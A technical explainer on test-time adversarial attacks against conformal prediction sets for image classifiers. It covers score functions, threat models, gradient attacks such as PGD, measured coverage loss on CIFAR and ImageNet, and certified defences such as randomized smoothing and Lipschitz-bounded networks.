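# Test-time adversarial attacks on conformal prediction sets

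## How conformal sets are built and what an attacker can change

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers. The user picks a rate in advance, say 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the true answer at least that often. In classification, the answers are labels. Where an ordinary classifier returns "fox" for a photograph, a conformal predictor returns a conformal set such as {fox, dog}. A larger set signals a less certain prediction. The method works with any trained model and makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but the data used for tuning and the data met in use must come from the same source.

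An adversarial attack deliberately violates that condition. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a classifier return a wrong label with high confidence, even when a person sees no difference. A test-time attack makes such changes after the model and its tuning are fixed. Against a conformal predictor, it can push the true label out of the set, so that sets meant to be 90% reliable are wrong far more than 10% of the time, or it can add so many labels that nobody can act on the set.

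### Split conformal prediction

Most work on attacks concerns split conformal prediction, which sets part of the data aside for tuning. A 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues first described it, according to the historical notes in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The user picks an error level α (0.1 for 90% coverage) and then proceeds as follows.

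1. Train a model on one part of the data and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly.
2. Take n held-out examples, the calibration data, and compute the score of each one's true label.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. This number is the calibrated threshold, q̂.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label that scores at most q̂.

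If the rank in the third step is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the chosen α. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set contains every label.

The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability p(y | x) that the model gives the label:

s_LAC(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

A label enters the set when its probability is at least 1 − q̂. The name LAC comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016), which proved that when the true class probabilities are known, a single threshold on them gives the smallest average set among all rules with the same coverage. Other papers call this score HPS, THR or TPS, and some reverse its sign. For example, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses a conformity score that is high for a good fit and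 keeps the labels that score above the threshold.

One floor for all inputs has a drawback, which Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, describe: it treats an input where one label has probability near 1 the same way as an input where the probability is spread evenly over all labels, and coverage on particular kinds of input suffers. Their adaptive prediction sets (APS) score uses the whole ranking. It adds up the probability of every label ranked above y and then a random share of y's own probability:

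s_APS(x, y) = Σ p(y′ | x) over all y′ with p(y′ | x) > p(y | x), plus u · p(y | x)

Here u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a simpler version that counts the label's own probability in full, which amounts to u = 1. (Anyone who implements APS from the printed algorithm of Romano and colleagues should know that it takes the threshold as the k-th largest calibration score, where the argument needs the k-th smallest.)

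### The guarantee and what it needs

The central theorem holds for any score, good or bad. If calibration and test data are exchangeable, then

P(true label in the conformal set) ≥ 1 − α

and if no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 500 calibration examples the two bounds are 0.2 percentage points apart. A poor model still gets its coverage, and pays for it with large sets.

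Data points are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, but the condition is weaker than independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping these variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, even though each carries information about the other.

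To prove coverage, we rank the test example's true-label score together with the n calibration scores. The score function came from other data, so all n+1 scores are exchangeable, and the test score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. The true label is in the set exactly when that rank is at most k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which has probability k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α. If an attacker raises the test score but leaves the calibration scores unchanged, the ranks are no longer equally likely, and the proof no longer guarantees coverage.

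Even without an attacker, the guarantee is marginal. It holds on average over the random draw of calibration data and test inputs, but not necessarily for any particular input or class. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, where one class makes up 95% of the data. A rule that controls only overall error can cover the common class almost always and the rare class rarely. Guaranteeing coverage at every input would be better, but they cite Lei and Wasserman's result that, for continuous inputs, a distribution-free method could do this only by returning every label. An attacker can therefore bring coverage below 1 − α just by choosing hard natural inputs to submit, which breaks exchangeability as changing their pixels would.

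### A worked example

Suppose a classifier chooses between fox, dog and cat, and nine calibration images have LAC scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q̂ is the eighth smallest score, 0.45, and the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.55. With α = 0.1, the rank is 9, q̂ is 0.70 and the minimum probability drops to 0.30.

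Now take a test image of a fox, and two perturbed versions of it.

| Image | p(fox) | p(dog) | p(cat) | Set at α = 0.2 | Set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {fox} | {fox} |
| Perturbed, version A | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 | {dog} | {fox, dog} |
| Perturbed, version B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | empty | {fox, dog} |

At α = 0.2, version A produces the worst outcome for a user, a single confident-looking label that is wrong. Version B produces an empty set because no label reaches 0.55. Fox is still the most probable label in version B, so an ordinary accuracy test would count the attack as a failure, even though the conformal set no longer contains the true label.

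The harm from an empty set depends on how the system handles it. Empty sets also occur without an attacker, when the classes are well separated for the coverage demanded or when an input resembles none of them. Sadinle and colleagues propose either returning the single label of a baseline classifier or gradually lowering the floors until some label enters the set. Returning the baseline label would give {fox} for version B and undo the attack. In network security, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) treats an empty set as an abstention and passes the case to a human analyst. The analyst may well get it right, but an attacker who can produce empty sets at will can flood the analyst with work.

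The result depends as much on α as on the perturbation. At α = 0.1, neither version removes the fox label from the set, and both only enlarge the set from one label to two.

The APS score changes differently on the same images. With u fixed at 0.5 for illustration, the fox label scores 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 on the clean image. In version A the dog label has overtaken it, so fox scores 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.76. In version B fox is still the top label and scores 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, lower than on the clean image. Reducing the top label's probability therefore makes it more likely to stay in the prediction set under APS, until another label overtakes it and that label's full probability is added to its score. A perturbation tuned to one score can fail against the other.

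### Coverage as the attacked score distribution at q̂

The example generalises to a formula that Li states for network traffic but that holds for any input. Let F_clean(t) be the share of clean test inputs whose true label scores at most t, and F_adv(t) the same share after the attack. The true label enters when its score is at most q̂, so

coverage without attack = F_clean(q̂) ≈ 1 − α, and coverage under attack = F_adv(q̂).

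The attack does not change the threshold q̂, which is the same in both expressions. The attacker only needs to raise the scores of test inputs, without altering the calibration data or the model. If the attack drives the probabilities of all true labels towards zero, their LAC scores approach 1 and coverage falls to zero.

If nine test images have the same true-label scores as the nine calibration images above, the sets cover eight of them at q̂ = 0.45. An attack that adds 0.25 to each score leaves five covered, and one that adds 0.44 (with scores capped at 1) leaves none. The images that lose coverage are those whose scores were close enough to the threshold for the shift to push them above it. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, derive a bound with the same structure for small perturbations. Under this bound,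 coverage can depart further from 1 − α when the test-time attack is stronger, when the model's output changes more steeply around the input, or when the true labels' probabilities are more densely concentrated around the calibration quantile. The bound is an approximation for small attacks and cannot predict the effect of a strong attack that moves nearly every score past q̂.

### The threat model

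A coverage figure under attack is meaningless without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do. For conformal sets, the threat model must specify what the attacker knows, what they can change, and by how much.

In the standard case, the input is an image and the attacker adds a small number to each pixel value. The change must stay within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any single pixel value, and an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) give the customary budgets on CIFAR, a benchmark of small colour photographs, as 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. They criticise earlier conformal work for testing only an ℓ2 budget of 0.125. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ2 budget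 of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, and a budget of 0.125 moves each by about 0.6 of a step. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget. Robustness at one budget therefore gives little reason to expect robustness at another.

Other kinds of data need different budgets. For graphs and binary features, Zargarbashi and colleagues count edits and set separate limits on how many bits the attacker may add and how many they may delete, a distinction that matters because such data are mostly zeros. Li's attacker on a computer network can change some properties of a connection directly, such as the number of packets it sends, can influence others only by repeating behaviour, and cannot change those the remote host determines. After each change, the evaluation recomputes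 totals and averages to keep the altered record consistent, although Li warns that a consistent record need not correspond to traffic anyone could send. With language models, the attacker may leave the question unchanged and alter the context around it, as in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026). No norm naturally measures such a change, so the budget describes what text the attacker may insert.

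Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or must build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. This access makes a large difference. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they ran and 64% against transfer attacks.

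Most attacks also use the true label, since they aim to make that label seem like a poor fit for the input. Assuming the attacker knows the label is reasonable when the attacker produced the input, but less so when the attacker intercepts somebody else's data.

In conformal prediction, an attacker may also know α and q̂. As the table shows, the same image can defeat the set at one α but not at another, so an attacker who knows q̂ can aim for exactly the shift needed to defeat it. Li distinguishes an oblivious attacker, who draws random changes without seeing the calibration data or the threshold, from one who queries the target model for the true label's score at every round of the search. Testing a defence only against oblivious attackers does little to show that it would withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed against the complete system, including its score and any defence.

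### How attackers search for a perturbation

Nearly all the experiments on images borrow their algorithms from earlier work on ordinary classifiers. The oldest in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the model's loss L with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

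x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

They explain the attack's success using a linear model. If the model has n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing every input by ε can shift the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM trades strength for speed and does not look for the smallest or most damaging perturbation. Qian and Xing use FGSM throughout their experiments because its single gradient step lets them test many budgets quickly. Because the attack is relatively weak, their coverage figures may overstate how well the defence works.

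Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. At each round it moves a short distance η along the sign of the gradient and then projects the result back into the set of allowed perturbations:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. It is evidence from the networks they tried, and they concede that isolated worse points may exist.

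Later work showed that testing with PGD can overstate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace part of the problem to the fixed step size and part to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model gives the true label a probability close to 1. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for all but two, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

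The main defence at the level of the model is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. Formally it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the maximum being over all allowed δ

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with an attack such as PGD, then updates the parameters by ordinary gradient descent on the attacked inputs. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner step and reduced the error rate on images attacked with FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

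None of these algorithms was designed to attack conformal sets. This matters less for the LAC score, because the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), rises exactly when the score, 1 − p(y | x), rises. PGD on that loss therefore already pushes the true label towards exclusion from the set. Under APS, the loss and the score don't always rise together, as version B of the fox image shows. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when the most probable label changes, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of coverage.

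### Two goals and two ways to calibrate

A coverage attack is a perturbation chosen to push the true label out of the conformal set. Its success is measured by coverage, the share of test inputs whose set contains the true label. A size attack is a perturbation chosen to make the set larger, and is measured by set size, the average number of labels in a set. A size attack tries to bring the scores of wrong labels below q̂ and may leave the true label in the set, so a study that reports only coverage can miss it entirely. Under LAC, a set can contain at most 1/(1 − q̂) labels, because each label needs a probability of at least 1 − q̂ and the probabilities sum to one.

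Results also depend on how the defender computes the threshold q̂. Under clean calibration, the defender uses unaltered data and the attacker changes only test inputs. Under attacked calibration, the defender uses data altered by an attack, usually the one used at test time. This can restore coverage, but only by loosening the threshold and widening the sets. Both differ from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the calibration data to lower coverage.

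## Attacked images against clean calibration: the first measurements and the provable floor

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) introduced the first conformal method meant to withstand test-time attacks under clean calibration. To show the need for it, they tested the ordinary method on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19, a convolutional network designed in 2014, calibrated to 90% coverage. The prediction sets contained the true label for about 90% of clean test images and about 30% of attacked ones.

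### Coverage on three image benchmarks

Their main experiments use ResNets, a slightly later family of convolutional networks. They use a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same format in 100 classes, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After training, they randomly split the held-out images into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeat the split 50 times. Each half has 5,000 images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 25,000 for ImageNet, so coverage figures vary by chance by roughly half a percentage point.

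The attack is white-box PGD with an ℓ2 budget δ of 0.125 for CIFAR and 0.25 for ImageNet. A budget of 0.25 spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet input changes each value by about a sixth of one brightness step. The table gives the results for the LAC score with a coverage target of 90%.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
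| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

Coverage also fell far below the target under the APS score. DenseNet lost about as much coverage on the CIFAR benchmarks as ResNet and VGG did.

The small budget that Liu and colleagues criticise makes the result more worrying for an undefended network, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every perturbation that the smaller one allows. The percentages were measured on networks of that period, trained without any defence. Coverage again dropped drastically under perturbations too small to see when Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) attacked standard conformal sets in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*.

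### Wrong labels and empty sets

Coverage can fall because sets shrink or because they include the wrong labels. Gendler and colleagues ran the same ResNets on clean test images and found average set sizes similar to those under attack, so on average the attacked sets held the wrong labels rather than fewer labels. A user monitoring set size would have seen nothing unusual.

The table's two attacked columns show that on CIFAR-100 the attacked network ranks the true label first for 12.2% of images, while the set contains it for 29.2%. For at least 17% of the images, therefore, the set keeps the true label even though the network ranks a wrong one higher. On CIFAR-10 the two figures differ by 0.6 points, so the sets give almost no protection beyond the network's single best guess.

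The VGG-19 failed differently. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 55.0%, while its coverage was about 30%. So for at least roughly a quarter of the images, the network ranked the true label first but the conformal set left it out. Under LAC, a set that excludes the top-ranked label also excludes every other label, so these sets were empty.

The coverage target causes this. The network is right on 93.1% of clean images, so to bring coverage down to 90%, the threshold has to reject the correct top label on at least 3% of them. A label therefore needs a high probability to enter the set. The attacker only needs to lower the network's confidence, without changing its answer, as in version B of the fox image. A system that returned the top label whenever the set was empty would have covered at least 55% of the attacked images. A 95% coverage target would also have loosened the threshold,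 but it would have made the sets larger.

### A floor under coverage

A measured coverage of 27% shows that coverage can fall that far, but a better attack might push it further. Gendler and colleagues therefore also looked for a floor that holds against every attack within the budget. Their argument needs a number M such that no allowed perturbation raises the score of any label by more than M:

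s(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M

Take a test image whose true label scores at most q̂ − M before the attack. Afterwards it scores at most q̂ − M + M = q̂, so the label stays in the set. The attacker can only remove true labels whose clean scores lie between q̂ − M and q̂. In terms of the score distribution,

coverage under attack ≥ F_clean(q̂ − M)

The defender cannot observe F_clean directly, but the calibration scores are a sample from it. Theorem 2 of the paper accordingly sets the floor at the share of calibration scores at or below q̂ − M. (If k of the n scores lie there, the exact value is k/(n+1).)

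The nine calibration images from the fox example had q̂ = 0.45 at α = 0.2. If an attack can raise scores by at most M = 0.25, clean scores up to 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 stay within the threshold. Five of the nine scores are that low, so the coverage floor is 5/10, or 50%. This is far below the 80% target because three of the eight scores the threshold admits are above 0.20.

By the same inequality, if the defender raises the threshold to q̂ + M, every label in the clean image's ordinary set also enters the attacked image's set, so coverage stays at 1 − α or more. The defender can choose between this larger set with the full guarantee and the ordinary set with a known floor on coverage.

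The floor is useful only when M is small. For an undefended network, M is close to 1 because LAC scores run from 0 to 1 and a small perturbation can move them across most of that range. q̂ − M is then near or below zero, and the floor vanishes.

### Smoothing the score with noise

To obtain a small M for any network, Gendler and colleagues borrow randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying ordinary classifiers. They replace the score of an image by its average over many noisy copies of the image:

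s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( average of s(x + v, y) ), with v drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here v adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. For example, an average score of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1.

Noise limits the attacker because the noisy copies of an image form a cloud, and the attack moves this cloud by at most δ. If σ is large compared with δ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and an average over one cannot differ much from an average over the other. In the worst case the base score is 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, and the attack moves the image straight towards the side where it is 1. The average is then Φ(a) before the attack, for some number a, and Φ(a +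 δ/σ) after it. Applying Φ⁻¹ leaves a shift of exactly δ/σ. A 2019 lemma by Salman and colleagues, which the paper uses, shows that no score with values between 0 and 1 can shift further. Hence

M = δ/σ

for every network, and for both LAC and APS.

With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, M is 0.5. Suppose the calibrated threshold on the transformed scale is 0.40. The table shows the three relevant levels converted back to the probability, averaged over the noise, that the network must assign to a label.

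| Level | Transformed score | Average probability needed | Labels that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q̂ − M | −0.10 | 0.54 | stay in the ordinary set under any allowed attack |
| q̂ | 0.40 | 0.34 | enter the ordinary set |
| q̂ + M | 0.90 | 0.18 | enter the enlarged set |

The floor is the share of calibration scores at or below −0.10. If 4,100 of 5,000 scores lie there, the floor is 82%. The last column of probabilities also shows how much larger the sets can get under the full guarantee. Since the probabilities sum to one, the ordinary set can hold at most two labels, while the enlarged set can hold up to five.

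More noise reduces M but makes the images harder to classify. Even though Gendler and colleagues trained their ResNet-110 on noisy images, its accuracy on otherwise clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.9% without noise to 75.2% at σ = 0.25 and 48.0% at σ = 1. They found that σ = 2δ, which makes M = 0.5, gave small sets on all three benchmarks. Noise training is essential, because with a network trained only on clean images, the enlarged sets averaged 9 of the 10 CIFAR-10 labels.

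### Coverage with the smoothed score

They then attacked the smoothed score while keeping the ordinary threshold, using a version of PGD that differentiates through the smoothing. Coverage under LAC was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet. Smoothing does not account for all of the rise from about 30%, because the network also changed. Under attack, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had 65.2% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for the plain one.

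These averages hide differences between classes. On CIFAR-10, coverage under LAC varied greatly by class and tended to be too low for birds, cats, deer and dogs. Coverage under APS varied less between classes, and the sets were larger.

The enlarged threshold brought coverage under attack slightly above 90% on all three benchmarks. It also pushed coverage on clean images above the target, since the method always allows for an attack. An earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues, which estimates from the data how much distribution shift to expect, missed the target when the network was trained only on clean images. Clean calibration data contain no information about the attacker's budget, so the defender has to specify that budget.

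### An error in the floor

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in Theorem 2. The coverage that the theorem bounds is a fixed number, a probability over all possible calibration sets and test images, but the floor is computed from one calibration set and would change with another. For some calibration sets, the floor can therefore be higher than the coverage it is meant to bound. The proof mistakenly applies a lemma about a coverage level fixed in advance to a level computed from the data. They found the same mistake in the 2024 paper by Zargarbashi's group.

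The floor needs only a small correction when the calibration set is large. For independent draws, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap between a sample's distribution and the true one at every threshold at once. With 5,000 scores, subtracting about two percentage points from the floor makes it valid with 99% confidence. With 200 scores, the same confidence requires subtracting about eleven points.

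Smoothing requires an average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute exactly. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image, but they did not account for the error in this estimate, which leaves a separate gap. A 2024 method by Yan, Romano and Weng accounts for the error, but produces larger sets.

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid both problems by using a single noisy copy of each image. They add noise once to every calibration image and once to the test image, then proceed as usual. Independent noise leaves the data exchangeable, so coverage without an attack is still at least 1 − α. For a given test image, let β be the probability, over its own noise, that the set contains the true label. The smoothing argument shows that an attack of ℓ2 length r cannot push this probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). This function is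 convex, so its average over all images is at least its value at the average β, which gives

coverage under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ )

The right-hand side depends only on α, r and σ, so the defender knows it before seeing any data. For 90% nominal coverage, it is 78.3% at r/σ = 0.5, 61.1% at r/σ = 1 and 23.6% at r/σ = 2. To guarantee 90% under attack at r/σ = 0.5, the defender calibrates to 96.3% instead. The noise has to be fresh, since an attacker who knew the draws in advance could break the guarantee. Single draws also make the sets vary more between runs.

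The method is much faster than averaging. With a large vision model, it processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while a smoothing method that used 128 copies per image and produced comparable prediction sets took almost six hours.

### Bounds from both sides

Massena and colleagues obtain M from the network itself, without noise. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Ordinary networks usually have such a constant, but computing it exactly is intractable and the available estimates are very loose. Massena and colleagues therefore train networks whose layers keep L at 1 by construction. Changing an image by ε in ℓ2 length then changes each raw output by at most ε.

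They turn the raw output f_y for label y into a score with a sigmoid function:

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f_y(x) − b) / T )

where b and T are constants that the user chooses. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so an attack can move this score by at most M = ε/(4T). With T = 0.1, for illustration, a budget of 0.03 gives M = 0.075.

For each image they define two sets around the one that the attacker will produce. The restrictive set keeps only the labels whose score stays at or below q̂ under every allowed perturbation. The conservative set keeps every label whose score some allowed perturbation could bring to q̂ or below. Whatever the attacker does, the resulting set contains the restrictive one and lies inside the conservative one, so

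coverage of restrictive sets ≤ coverage under attack ≤ coverage of conservative sets

To repair the error in the earlier floor, they measure the two outer quantities on a separate batch of m evaluation images, which played no part in setting q̂. They then widen the interval to allow for the finite sample. The result holds for all budgets at once with a probability that the user sets, 99.99% in their experiments. With m = 5,000 and 90% of the images passing the restrictive test, the allowance lowers the floor by about 2.5 percentage points. (Their appendix proves the bounds with an extra term of 1/m, which the main theorem leaves out. At this sample size it amounts to 0.02 points.)

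They computed these bounds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they used 3,000 calibration and 5,000 evaluation images, and for ImageNet 15,000 and 35,000. On CIFAR-10 the floor was higher than the one they obtained with CROWN, a formal verification program that bounds a network's outputs. Each technique ran on a network suited to it, so the difference may partly reflect the networks as well as the bounds.

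The lower bound is more informative about an attacker than the upper bound. To reach the upper bound, a perturbation would have to bring the true label into the set. An attacker trying to reduce coverage can always leave the image unchanged, so coverage under the worst attack never exceeds clean coverage, which is already below the upper bound. The upper bound matters for perturbations whose purpose is unknown.

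They report how large the sets are under the full guarantee at small attack budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, conservative sets from a 1-Lipschitz network averaged 1.89 labels and covered 92.8% of test images. On ImageNet with ε = 0.02, they averaged 111 labels and covered 97.4%. At the same ImageNet budget, the smoothing method of Zargarbashi et al. (2024), using 1,024 noisy copies per image, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the 1-Lipschitz network.

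A set of 111 labels is still of little practical use, even though the attack budget is only ε = 0.02. If an image is stored in whole brightness steps, that budget lets an attacker change at most 26 of its 150,528 values by one step each. The budget of 0.25 in the 2022 experiments allows 4,064 such changes.

The networks are also less accurate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Massena and colleagues, a 1-Lipschitz network classified 72.6% of images correctly, and its ordinary conformal sets averaged 2.07 labels. The sets from a standard ResNet-50 averaged 1.09 labels at 90% coverage.

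### The distance between an attack and a proof

For each image, a measured attack tries some of the allowed perturbations. The worst allowed perturbation is at least as harmful as the one the attack found, so measured coverage is an upper estimate of worst-case coverage. A proof covers every allowed perturbation but usually has to assume worse behaviour than the network really shows, and so it gives a lower estimate:

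provable floor ≤ worst-case coverage ≤ measured coverage

For the undefended CIFAR-10 network of 2022, the left-hand side is effectively zero and the right-hand side is 27.3%. Worst-case coverage could lie anywhere between them, but even 27.3% is far below the 90% target.

The interval is much narrower with the smoothed score. Gendler and colleagues found their floor close to the measured coverage for both scores, and suggested that a better attack on the smoothed score might close some of the remaining gap. The flaw in the theorem moves that floor by a couple of points at their sample size. Gendler and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against the attack they used, with the same budget and noise. LAC coverage with the ordinary threshold moved slightly closer to 90%, and APS coverage moved slightly further from it. They warn that a more effective attack could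 lower coverage further here too.

The formula for a single noisy copy helps explain why floors tend to be pessimistic. It guarantees 78.3% at r/σ = 0.5, while Gendler and colleagues measured 86.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same ratio, though with averaged scores and a different procedure. The formula assumes the least favourable case, in which every image has the same 90% chance of being covered and the attack can lower that chance. If instead 90% of images were covered whatever the noise and the other 10% never were, coverage would stay at 90% under attack. Real data lie between these extremes, and Zargarbashi and colleagues call their guarantee very conservative because it uses no information about the scores or the inputs.

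A floor also applies only to attacks within its budget. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that the smoothing defence with the enlarged threshold missed its coverage target under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers ℓ2 attacks up to a chosen δ. An ℓ∞ attack of that size can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about fourteen times the 0.125 used in the original CIFAR experiments. With σ = 0.25, M would be about 7, which would reduce the floor to zero and put practically every label in the enlarged set. Bringing M back to 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, too much for any network to recognise anything in the image.

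## Attacks aimed at the nonconformity score itself

The 2022 coverage figures came from attacks designed to make a classifier pick the wrong label. These attacks are also the right ones for pushing the true label out of a LAC prediction set. With APS or scores averaged over noise, however, a different perturbation can lower coverage more, so a test that uses the classifier's loss may overstate coverage.

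### When a wrong prediction breaks the set

Under LAC, PGD takes the same steps whether it attacks the cross-entropy loss or the nonconformity score. The gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the score divided by p(y | x), which is positive, so both gradients point the same way, and PGD uses only their sign or direction. The gradients do differ in length. The LAC gradient shrinks toward zero as p(y | x) approaches zero, and *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) discusses the same effect as an obstacle when training a network on this score. The cross-entropy loss is therefore the better choice for an attack whose step size depends on the gradient's length.

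The attacks differ in when they have succeeded. The classifier errs once any other label overtakes the true one. The set loses the true label once p(y | x) drops below 1 − q̂. With K possible labels, q̂ decides how the two events relate:

- If q̂ is below 0.5, every misclassified image also loses coverage, because a label that is not on top has a probability of at most one half.
- If q̂ is at least 1 − 1/K, every image that loses coverage is also misclassified, because a label with a probability below 1/K cannot be on top.
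- Between these values, either event can happen without the other.

With two labels and q̂ = 0.5, the top label changes and the true label leaves the prediction set at the same point, apart from ties. With ten labels and q̂ = 0.92, the true label leaves the set only when its probability falls below 0.08, so an attacker who stops as soon as the top label changes will often stop too early. PGD with a fixed number of steps avoids this mistake because it keeps lowering the true label's probability after the top label has changed.

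### APS: the probability at and below the true label

For APS, split the model's probabilities into three parts: A, the total for labels ranked above the true one; p, the true label's own probability; and B, the total for labels ranked below it. Since A + p + B = 1,

s_APS = A + u·p = 1 − B − (1 − u)·p

and the true label drops out exactly when

B + (1 − u)·p < 1 − q̂.

The attacker therefore has to reduce the total probability of the true label and the labels ranked below it, and raising one other label above the true label may not be enough. For example, if q̂ = 0.95 and u = 0.5, the left-hand side has to fall below 0.05.

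| Attacked probabilities | B + (1 − u)·p | APS score | True label in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (wrong), 0.30 (true), 0.10 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
| 0.97 (wrong), 0.02 (true), 0.01 (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.98 | no |

An accuracy test counts both attacks as successes, but only the second breaks the set.

The attacker does not normally know u, which the defender draws anew for each input. Averaged over u, the chance of excluding the true label is (A + p − q̂)/p, limited to the range 0 to 1. This chance is 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. It is 37.5% when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 for the true label, and 0.02.

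Cross-entropy depends only on the true label's probability, p, and not on how the remaining probability divides into A and B. Suppose an attacker of a ten-label classifier can reach either of two outcomes. In the first, the true label has probability 0.03, a single rival has 0.81 and the other eight labels have 0.02 each. In the second, the true label has 0.04, the rival has 0.95 and the other eight share 0.01. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first outcome, where the true label scores 0.825 and stays in the set, even though the second would raise its score to 0.97 and remove it.

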